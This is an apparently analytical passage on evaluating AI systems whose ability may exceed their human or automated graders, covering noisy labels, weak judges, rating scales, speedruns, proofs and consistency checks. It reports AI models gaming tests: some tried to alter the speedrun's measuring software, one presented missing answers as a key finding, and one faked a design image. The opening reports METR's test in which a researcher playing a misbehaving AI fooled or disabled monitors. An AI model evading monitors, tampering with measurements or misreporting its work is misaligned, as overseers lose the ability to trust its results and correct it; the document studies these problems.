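METR's *Progress Report* describes another approach, which doesn't require a model to be incapable. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined whether AI agents inside four companies could run without human knowledge or permission. It found that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small operation like this, but not the ability to hide a large one from an active investigation. To test the safeguards, a METR researcher at Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's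 notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR's conclusion therefore depends on companies being able to read a model's reasoning. METR expects such operations to become substantially more plausible within months.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence on acceleration at Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even researchers who saw this evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

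## When does a better system receive a worse score?

Ceilings, caps and short question lists can give a better system the same score as a weaker one. When the reference is a person's answer or judgement, the better system can even score lower, as Cedar did when the library used its expert's transcription as the answer key. An imperfect reference doesn't always change the ranking, because the effect depends on whether the systems share its mistakes.

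### Labels that are 90% correct

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 emails as fraudulent or genuine, and 900 of their labels are right. The table shows three systems' scores, which measure how often each system agrees with the labels.

| System | Truly correct | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the reviewers' | 90% | 82% |
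| Repeats every mistake the reviewers made | 90% | 100% |

The system with unrelated mistakes is right on 810 of the 900 correctly labelled emails. It is wrong on 10 of the other 100, where its answers match the wrong labels, so it scores 820 out of 1,000, or 82%. It still scores below the perfect system, although the gap is 8 points instead of the true 10. The copying system scores higher than both, even though it is no more accurate than the system with unrelated mistakes.

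To find out when the order changes, let r be the share of labels that are correct. Let c be the share of correctly labelled emails that a system gets right, and w the share of wrongly labelled ones that it gets right. Then

true accuracy = r × c + (1 − r) × w

score = r × c + (1 − r) × (1 − w)

A more accurate system receives a lower score when it improves more on wrongly labelled emails than on correctly labelled ones, because the score counts a right answer on a wrongly labelled email as an error. Suppose an upgrade gets 50 more emails right, of which 20 have correct labels and 30 have wrong ones. The score gains 20 and loses 30, so it falls by 10.

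This is why score reversal tends to appear late. A weak system gets many of the correctly labelled emails wrong, so its score rises as it improves. A system that already agrees with nearly every label must make most of its further progress on emails that the reviewers got wrong. Systems trained on the reviewers' labels are especially likely to reach this point, because they also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

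### Predicting professionals at Go

Go is a clear test because game results show which player is stronger. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned the game from its rules alone by playing against itself. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a second neural network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves. They then counted how often each network's top-ranked move in a professional game matched the professional's.

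The human-trained network was better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network at predicting professionals' moves and who had won their games. Yet AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training, so ranking the two by agreement with professionals puts the weaker player first. The accuracy figures describe the networks alone, but in games each player also used its network to search ahead. Part of AlphaGo Zero's advantage may have come from guiding that search better.

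Accuracy at predicting professional moves was not always a misleading measure. When the researchers switched to a more modern type of network, accuracy improved and playing strength rose by more than 600 rating points. When they merged two networks, one for choosing moves and one for judging positions, accuracy fell slightly but strength rose by about another 600 points. A player with a 600-point lead has an expected score of 97%. Anyone who chose between designs by this accuracy would have correctly adopted the more modern network but wrongly rejected the merger.

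DeepMind knew before AlphaGo Zero that predicting human moves was the wrong target. The original AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself, and Silver (2016) describes the second stage as a move towards "the correct goal of winning games". AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and came to prefer previously unknown corner sequences. A larger version then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online.

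### Ranking world champions with a weaker engine

Researchers once used a chess program as the reference for players stronger than it was. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko describe ranking fourteen world champions in 2006 with Crafty, a program rated about 2620. They measured how much lower Crafty scored each move than its own preferred move. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the smallest average difference. Their original article, ChessBase's *Computers choose*, acknowledges that Crafty may have been weaker than some of the champions, but argues that small errors would cancel out over more than 37,000 positions.

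Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measured how much a champion played like Crafty. Crafty would come first by definition, and engines stronger than Crafty would tend to rank in reverse order of strength, since the stronger they were, the less they would play like it. Riis's best example was a bishop move by Garry Kasparov against Nigel Short in 2001. Riis called it crushing and possibly the only winning move, but Crafty scored it as an error of more than two pawns and didn't rank it among its top 20 moves.

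In a reply printed with Riis's review, Guid and Bratko offered a simplified calculation. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p, the engine finds it with probability e, and there are n inferior moves that each is equally likely to choose by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the engine will agree with the player in a share of positions equal to

p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e) ÷ n

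With ten inferior moves and an engine that is right 70% of the time, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All the scores are far too low, but the players are in the correct order. With one inferior move, the formula gives the 82% from the email example.

The arithmetic and Riis's objection to using Crafty to evaluate stronger engines are both right, but they rest on different assumptions about mistakes. Guid and Bratko's formula treats a player's mistakes as independent of the engine's. It therefore predicts 49.9% agreement for any player who is right 70% of the time, even one identical to the engine, which would agree with it in every position. The independence assumption would also fail for a stronger engine that finds all of Crafty's good moves and corrects some of its bad ones. It isn't obvious which assumption fits human champions better.

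Later tests partly supported Guid and Bratko, who repeated the analysis with Crafty searching only two half-moves ahead and with three stronger engines. Capablanca still scored better than Max Euwe, and Euwe better than Wilhelm Steinitz, in every test. But Crafty had ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at every depth, while the much stronger Rybka 3 put Kasparov first and gave Bobby Fischer a considerably better score. A weak reference could therefore reliably separate champions only when their scores were far apart.

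Agreement between engines doesn't prove that Capablanca was the best player, because they could all favor the same style. Guid and Bratko caution that he tended towards simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. According to ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot later analyzed 26,000 champions' games with Stockfish, assuming that its moves were almost perfect. This addresses the objection about Crafty's strength, but the objection about style remains. Riis pointed out that in a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play, but some are much more likely to make a human opponent go wrong.

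### Translations better than the reference

Many automatic measures of machine translation score a system by comparing its output with a human translation, called the reference. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, also has people mark the errors in a sample of translations. They mark errors in the reference the same way, so the results also show how good it was.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects results in which a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024.

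| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| English to German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

The next year's results covered more languages and mostly used a different marking scheme. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human references were in the top group in six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the other models in 14. The quality of a reference depends on the translator who wrote it. In 2023, before the general shift, the Chinese-to-English reference had already ranked 12th of 16.

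Reference-based scoring can't show that a translation is better than the reference. A simple measure such as chrF, which counts shared strings of characters, gives full marks to a translation identical to the reference. If the English-to-Spanish reference were scored against itself, it would come first in the competition, ahead of the seven entries that people ranked above it.

Errors in reference translations can also change how systems rank. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in the references with other names of the same kind, up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems switched order. These errors were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how many published rankings are wrong. But real references also contain mistakes with names, which made up 2.6% to 14.7% of the recorded errors in the three sets where they were counted separately.

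Some newer metrics judge a translation from the source text alone, but according to Kim and colleagues, no one has shown that they consistently outperform metrics that use a reference. Bias in automatic scores also need not come from the references. In 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference to bias in the automatic scores.

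The human rankings themselves depend on people recognizing when a translation is better than a professional's. It is plausible that they can, because finding faults in a translation is usually easier than producing a faultless one.

### How much work can a weaker judge save?

Developers often have one language model grade another because expert grading is slow and expensive, but the judge may be weaker than the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this can completely reverse a ranking. The reversal happens when several models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, the judge's answers serve as the key, and each model gets right every question the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The more accurate of any two models then scores lower. In the email formula, c is 100% for all of these models, so they differ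 only in w, and a higher w means a lower score.

The effect is milder with real models. Dorner and colleagues ranked the ten best models of July 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using the answers of Meta's Llama 3 70B as the key. Those answers were 79% correct. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

A judge whose marks usually match the true marks can still score a better model below a worse one. At 90% agreement, a model's score could be up to 10 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, researchers could trust the ranking of two models only if they were more than 20 points apart. For models 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

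An obvious remedy is to have experts mark a small sample. Researchers can measure the judge's bias on that sample, then subtract it from the judge's average on a much larger one. This removes the bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove that it saves surprisingly little expert work. Adding the judge's marks is worth at most multiplying the number of expert marks by

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the true marks and the judge's. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed two. A thousand expert marks plus any number of judge's marks are worth no more than 2,000 expert marks.

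This happens because too many of the judge's rejections are mistaken. Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge marks each answer correctly 90% of the time. The judge rejects 45 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 95 of the 950 right ones. About two thirds of its rejections are therefore mistaken, ρ² is only 0.25, and the factor is 1.34. Even a judge that caught every wrong answer would reject at least one right answer for each wrong one if it made as many mistakes as the system.

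In experiments with models available in 2024, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong judges graded much weaker models. The theorem also applies to human judges, such as crowd workers who are less accurate than the system. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the maximum factor rises to 20. A model that can't write a proof may still be able to check one, but it has no such advantage if it must solve the problem again to grade the answer.

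*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates a system's accuracy using the rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers. If researchers knew both rates exactly, they could calculate the accuracy from the judge's marks. The judge in the example accepts 90% of right answers, 10% of wrong ones and 86% of all answers, so the system's accuracy must be (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 95%. But a judge's rates on older systems may not hold for a new one. If the new system's correct answers are harder to follow, the judge may reject more of them, and the calculation will underestimate the system's accuracy.

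### Beating people without knowing the right answers

Correcting a judge this way requires at least some true answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a way to show, without any true answers, that a system is more accurate than the average human labeller. The method calculates the highest accuracy the average labeller could have and the lowest the system could have. If the system's minimum is above the labeller's maximum, the system must be better.

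The limit on people comes from how often they agree. Two people who both give the right label must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that one person's being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, which gives

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs)

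The strict version of this bound also counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the bound when there are only a few people. A less strict version leaves out these self-comparisons.

For the system, the researchers measure how often it agrees with the people's combined label, such as a majority vote. This rate is a lower bound on the system's true accuracy if, whenever the combined label is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. A system that copies the majority's mistakes violates this assumption, so its agreement rate overstates its accuracy.

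Suppose three people label the emails, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 82% of emails, so the less cautious upper limit on their average accuracy is 90.6%, close to the true 90%. The strict limit is 93.8%. Their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect system agrees with it on 97.2% of emails and exceeds both limits. The same system would score only 90% against a single person's labels, which is below both limits.

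Xu and colleagues applied the method to language models from around 2018 to 2020. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the strict limit on the average annotator was 90.4%. The model SemBERT agreed with the combined labels 91.9% of the time. On a test of sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment, the best model reached 59.1%, below even the less cautious limit of 66.0%. These models are long obsolete, but the method doesn't depend on how a system works.

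Its assumptions are harder to check. They held in an experiment where ten people judged the most common color or shape in a picture and the researchers knew the answers. For other tasks, Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few true labels if possible, which partly gives up the advantage of not needing any.

The method also works poorly when people make the same mistakes. If all three reviewers mislabel the same 100 emails, they agree every time, so the limit on their accuracy is 100% and no system can pass it. A perfect system would agree with their combined label on only 90% of emails. The same would happen with a tumor that no doctor can see.

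### Waiting for the diagnosis

Sometimes the correct labels become known only later. In Manheim's example, a program detects cancers that doctors can't see, and some of the patients develop a visible cancer within a year. Suppose doctors label 1,000 scans correctly except for ten early cancers, which they label as healthy. A program that reads every scan correctly scores 99.0% against the doctors' labels, while one that copies the doctors scores 100%.

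A year later, eight of the ten cancers have become visible, and someone corrects those labels. The better program now scores 99.8% and the copy 99.2%. With five corrected labels the two would have tied, and with fewer the copy would still be ahead, so follow-up has to reveal more than half of the disputed cancers to rank the programs correctly. Researchers comparing these two programs need to follow up only the ten patients whose scans the programs classify differently.

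To score the program against patients' outcomes, the hospital has to follow up patients whom the doctors considered healthy. If it checks only those whom the doctors diagnosed, it won't find the cancers they missed. The outcome also has to show what was true when the program read the scan. A cancer that appears a year later may have started after the scan, in which case the program was right to call the patient healthy.

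Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a surgeon removes a growth because the program flagged it, no cancer will appear later, and the warning may look like a false alarm unless a laboratory examines the tissue. Follow-up also can't show whether a treatment would have worked if doctors refuse to give it.

Waiting a year is also slow when developers release new models every few months. Hospitals can avoid the delay by testing a new program on old scans with known outcomes, as long as those outcomes were not in its training data.

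## How can capability beyond the best humans be measured?

Researchers can measure a system that is better than every available expert without asking a person for the right answer. They can score whether it beats other systems at a game, how much faster it makes a program run, whether it proves a theorem, or whether it contradicts itself. These approaches avoid the problem of errors in an answer key giving a better system a lower score, but each can fail in its own way.

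### Six losses in 1,000 games

When chess programs play each other, the Elo system turns the results into ratings. If a player's average score against an opponent is s, with a draw counting as half a win, the player's rating lead is

d = 400 × log₁₀(s ÷ (1 − s))

which is the earlier formula for the expected score, solved for the lead. Leads add up. If one program leads a second by 200 points and the second leads a third by 200, the first should score 91% against the third, even if the two never meet. The scale can keep growing as long as someone writes a program that beats the current best.

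Draws make it hard to measure differences between the strongest chess programs. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so the closer two programs come to perfection, the less often either wins. Even a perfect player would only draw with an opponent that never made a losing mistake, and the two would be rated equal. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, and won 155, lost six and drew 839. That is a score of 57.45%, or a rating lead of only 52 points. If the rating formula ignored draws, the lead would be 565 points.

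Testers get around this by starting games from unbalanced positions. The programs play each position twice, once from each side. If White's advantage is almost large enough to win, the stronger program may win with White and draw with Black, which gives it 1.5 points out of 2 and a rating lead of 191 points. If the advantage is too large, White wins both games and the programs are level again, so testers look for positions near the border between a draw and a win. Stockfish's developers compare new versions this way.

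The ranking is reliable, but the size of the lead depends on the openings. The same two programs could be 7 points apart from the normal starting position and 191 points apart from unbalanced ones.

Taking away some of the stronger player's pieces has a similar effect, and it makes games against people informative again. In January 2016, the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn. Nakamura drew three and lost one. But a handicap isn't a fixed unit either, because an extra pawn is worth far more to a grandmaster than to a beginner, who will soon lose it.

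Elo also assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will beat a weak one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet human amateurs could beat it. KataGo beats the amateurs, so no set of ratings can predict all three results. A rating measures strength against the opponents a system has played, and a superhuman system can still have a weakness that those opponents never looked for.

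### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Most benchmarks have no opponents, but a formula like Elo's can link them, with the benchmark taking the opponent's place. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a latent scale, which means an ability scale inferred from many test results, with no fixed top. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how it combines nearly 40 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

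1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Nobody knows any of these values in advance, so the researchers choose the ones that together fit all the scores best. Models count as capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as difficult if capable models do badly on them.

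Suppose there are two tests, one easy and one hard, both with a steepness of 1. The first model takes only the easy test and scores 50%. The second scores 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. The third takes only the hard test and scores 95%. The formula puts the second model 2.9 units above the first and the third 2.9 above the second, so the third is 5.9 above the first although they have no test in common.

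The chain also explains why a model's value can change when the index is refitted, even if the model has answered no new questions. Suppose results from newer models show that scores on the hard test rise twice as steeply with capability as the researchers had estimated. The third model's 95% would then put it only 1.5 units above the second, and its lead over the first would shrink to 4.4.

A model's published value can change over time. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By November 11, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* listed Astra at 169 and the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. A refit, new test results for Astra or both could explain Astra's three-point rise. The rise is larger than Astra's original two-point lead over Fable 5.1, so only values from the same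 fit are safe to compare.

The five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra is easier to interpret as time. Epoch AI estimated in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap represents roughly four months of progress at that rate.

Epoch AI calls the index "saturation-proof" because it can compare an old model with a new one even after the old one's tests have become too easy. But to separate the newest models from each other, it still needs benchmarks on which those models make mistakes. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, which would be one mistake on a test of 50 questions. If a model made no mistakes on any benchmark, no finite capability score would fit its results best. METR has the same problem with time horizons.

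### Where would a human expert stand?

Epoch AI acknowledges that an ECI value is abstract on its own, and translates it into the score that a model with that value should get on each benchmark. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* instead compares models with people. It enters groups of people into the data as if they were models, using human scores from published studies, and uses the formula to place them on the same scale as the models. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scores 2.81 on this scale, which has different units from the ECI.

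| Group | Estimated capability | Human scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on ScienceQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 96.8% on GSM8K, 40% on MATH level 5, 72.4% on OSWorld |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, 89.8% on MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, 79.6% on PRBench Finance |
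| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on GeoBench, 90% on MATH level 5 |

The last column gives reasons not to trust the middle column very far. "Top performer" is based on the scores of two people, the best player at working out where a photograph was taken and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The committee's 79.6% is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other, not a test score. The generalists' 21.9% is worse than guessing on a four-choice test because GPQA Diamond uses questions that non-experts had got wrong.

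The lab also had to leave out eight of 38 benchmarks, because average humans scored above experts when all were included. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests, which AI finds hard, while experts had mostly taken science tests. The scale measures how difficult a test is for AI, which differs from how difficult it is for people. When the lab filled in guesses for the missing expert scores, most expert groups moved back above the average human, so missing data explains much of the anomaly.

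The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extrapolates the trend and forecasts that models will reach the level of the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval leaves out uncertainty about what that level is, which is surely the larger source of uncertainty. A latent scale can extend above the best humans, but we can't tell from these data where on the scale a model passes them.

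### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has compared the index with models' performance on tasks closer to those in a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the output against the rubric they would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

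Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong and colleagues still count this as failing because they would reject or send back all of that work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

Three weeks later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but on Epoch AI's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

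This doesn't make the index wrong, because two models with the same average can have different strengths. In Lee's figures for the earlier pair, for example, Astra was ahead overall, but Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. Epoch AI's work also involves more open-ended judgment than most benchmarks, and with so few tasks, a gap of 17 points may be partly luck. But someone choosing between the two models by their index values would have expected no gap.

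The work tasks can't extend the scale upwards because the rubric only measures performance up to what an employee has to deliver. Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. The study tests whether the index predicts useful work below the human standard, and nobody has an equivalent test for work above it.

### Seconds instead of marks

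A score that is a physical or mathematical quantity, such as running time, can keep improving after a system beats the best human result. Epoch AI recommends several benchmarks like this in addition to AlgoTune. ALE-Bench uses programming contest problems whose best possible solutions are unknown, such as planning delivery routes. PostTrainBench has an AI take a language model that can only continue text and train it to be useful.

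The reference score on PostTrainBench is 51.1%, the average test score of the versions that the models' own developers trained. Epoch AI rightly sees "no reason to stop" there, but the score is an average of ordinary benchmark results, so it can't exceed 100% and will level off before that.

In theory, training speed has no such limit. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) in the shortest time on the same hardware. By 2025 they had cut the record from 45 minutes to under three. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, described earlier, relied partly on a constrained version of this contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun.

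Measures of speed still have hidden limits. Suppose a program spends a tenth of its time reading data, and nothing can shorten that part. A system that makes the rest run 100 times faster speeds up the whole program 9.2 times, and one that makes the rest run 1,000 times faster speeds it up 9.9 times. The second system did ten times better on the part that could be improved, but the two scores are almost the same. Nobody chose this ceiling, unlike the 1.15 cap on ARC-AGI-3, and researchers may not know where it is.

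Equal gains don't always represent equal progress. Cutting the time for a task from 45 minutes to 42 saves as much time as cutting it from six to three, but the second change doubles the speed. Ratios are usually a better measure, though halving a record a second time may be easier or harder than halving it the first time.

The worst failure is cheating. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, in which models try to shorten the training of an image classifier. Fable improved on the best known solution by 22.0%, as measured by the test software, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. All three models also tried to change what the software measured, and Fable was the most persistent and ingenious. A system that is better at the task may well be better at fooling the test too. If it reports a time that no expert thought possible,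 experts can't tell from the number whether it found a better method or a flaw in the test.

Researchers can reduce the risk by rerunning the finished program on a separate machine, with a clock and an accuracy check that the model could never edit. This catches a model that tampered with the measurement, but not one that met the wording of the rules but not their intent, so someone still has to read the code.

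### An earlier model as the reference

An objective quantity can also be used to measure people working with AI. The natural reference is people working without it, but they are becoming hard to find. METR's first such study found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down by 20% in early 2025. METR began another in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) don't trust its data. They explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers refused to take part because they would have to do some of the work without AI. If those developers are the ones AI helps most, the study underestimates AI's effect. Becker and colleagues had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and they could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

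In a pilot published on November 30, 2026, METR randomly assigned every participant to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This design works however far the models are above people, and nobody has to work without AI. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people slower, Fable 5 could be 1.8 times better and still barely useful. METR could link successive comparisons into a chain, as Elo does, but the errors would multiply. If three steps were each measured as 1.8 when the true figure was 1.5, the chain would show a 5.8-fold speed-up instead of 3.4. The result also comes from a single task, speeding up a script,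 which is the kind of work at which models are strongest.

Active human time will eventually stop being a useful unit. If models can do the whole job from one instruction, the human part takes a few minutes whichever model is used, so the ratio mostly measures typing speed.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In 2019, the mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three integers whose cubes add up to 42. The search took more than a million hours of computing time, but anyone can check the result by cubing the three numbers and adding them. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is Epoch AI's collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and for which a program can check a proposed solution. Such problems are hard to devise, but Epoch AI can give the same ones to every new model.

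In 2026, AI also proved famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction.

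One such result is stronger evidence than a high score on most tests. Specialists had tried to prove the conjecture for more than 20 years, so the human baseline was clearly good enough. There was no answer key for the model to memorize or for an examiner to get wrong. Lean accepts a valid proof however unfamiliar it is, whereas the grandmasters would have marked down a strange move. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the conjecture they meant, but that is much easier than following the proof.

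A solved problem is a much less useful unit of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Nobody can say how many such solutions would equal resolving the Unique Games Conjecture. A latent scale estimates a question's difficulty from which systems answer it correctly, but every system had failed these problems until one succeeded.

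How long a problem has been open is a poor measure of its difficulty. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open, and resolved 13. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature that the website had missed, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new. The researchers concluded that the problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were hard.

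That study is unusual in reporting how many problems the system tried. A company that announces one proof may have attempted ten problems or 10,000, and readers can't tell which from the proof. Even with full reporting, the number of solved problems would be small. If one model solves three of 100 open problems and another solves five, the two-point difference is less than its standard error of 2.8 points. Solved problems also can't be reused, because later models may have read the published solutions.

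It can also be unclear whether a proof is the achievement of the AI or of the people who worked with it. OpenAI writes that Astra "helped solve" open problems. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song announced a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified those ideas themselves. A count of solved problems would record one success under either description.

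### Catching mistakes without an answer key

A 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain can't both be right, and you can tell this without knowing tomorrow's weather. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use this idea to test systems that know more than their examiners. They choose a rule that correct answers must obey, ask the system two or more questions connected by the rule, and look for answers that break it.

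Researchers tested AI systems for inconsistent answers in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A superhuman chess program sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, such as mirror images. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse over the coming years, which a record cannot do. An AI judge refused a defendant bail but granted it once the researchers added a felony to their criminal record. The researchers could identify these errors without knowing who was winning the chess game or whether the defendant deserved bail.

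Contradictions give a lower limit on a system's error rate, however much more capable the system is than its examiners. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions in two equivalent wordings, and the system contradicts itself on 80 of them. In each contradictory pair, exactly one answer is wrong, so at least 80 of its 2,000 answers, or 4%, are wrong.

Consistency checks set no matching upper limit on errors. A chess program that rates every position as equal gives mirror images the same rating, so it always passes that check, even though it can't tell a winning position from a losing one. A system can also be wrong about both questions in the same way. In the earlier email example, a classifier that copied the reviewers' mistakes could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about one email in ten.

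A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), measures the size of a forecaster's contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, the trader sells it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if its party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a profit of at least 20 cents. Across a set of language models, the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate when scored against real outcomes.

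That correlation makes consistency a useful early signal for forecasts that will take years to resolve. The correlation may not hold if developers train models to be consistent, because a model can learn to make its probabilities add up without learning anything about the events it forecasts. The signal is also weakest for the best systems, because once contradictions are rare, a system with one contradiction in 1,000 pairs isn't clearly better than a system with two.

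### Advice that nobody can check

Each of these methods needs a contest with a winner, a checkable result, or a logical rule that the right answers must obey. Much professional work has none of these, or has only a rule so weak that bad work satisfies it.

Capability beyond the best humans is usually assessed by human judges. Epoch AI suggests entering AI in competitions where people already judge one another's work, such as best-paper awards and short-story contests. In 2025, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions alongside human ones without difficulty, but they had already solved the problems themselves. A prize committee lacks that advantage when it judges work by an author more capable than its members.

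Judges and objective tests already rank the same models differently. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 matched or beat Claude Opus 5.5 on most benchmarks, but Opus 5.5 kept its lead on two ratings in which a judge compares finished work. The ratings are consistent with two explanations. Opus 5.5 may be better at documents that people have to read, and Mowshowitz does prefer it for editing. Or the judge may be unable to recognize the ways in which Fable 5.2's work is better.

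AI judges have the same weakness, and their grades can drift away from human grades as the systems they assess improve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human graders of the Remote Labor Index. The researchers adjusted an AI judge until it accepted 3.3% of the work of four earlier models, the same share that people had accepted. When they applied it to two newer models, it accepted far more of their work than people did. One of the newer models had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a design, and the picture didn't match the 3D model it was supposed to show.

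For now, people can grade much of this work because models are worse at it than people are. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are credible because an expert can usually explain what is wrong with a poor proposal. If a later model designed a useful evaluation but METR's staff couldn't see its value, they would probably reject it too.

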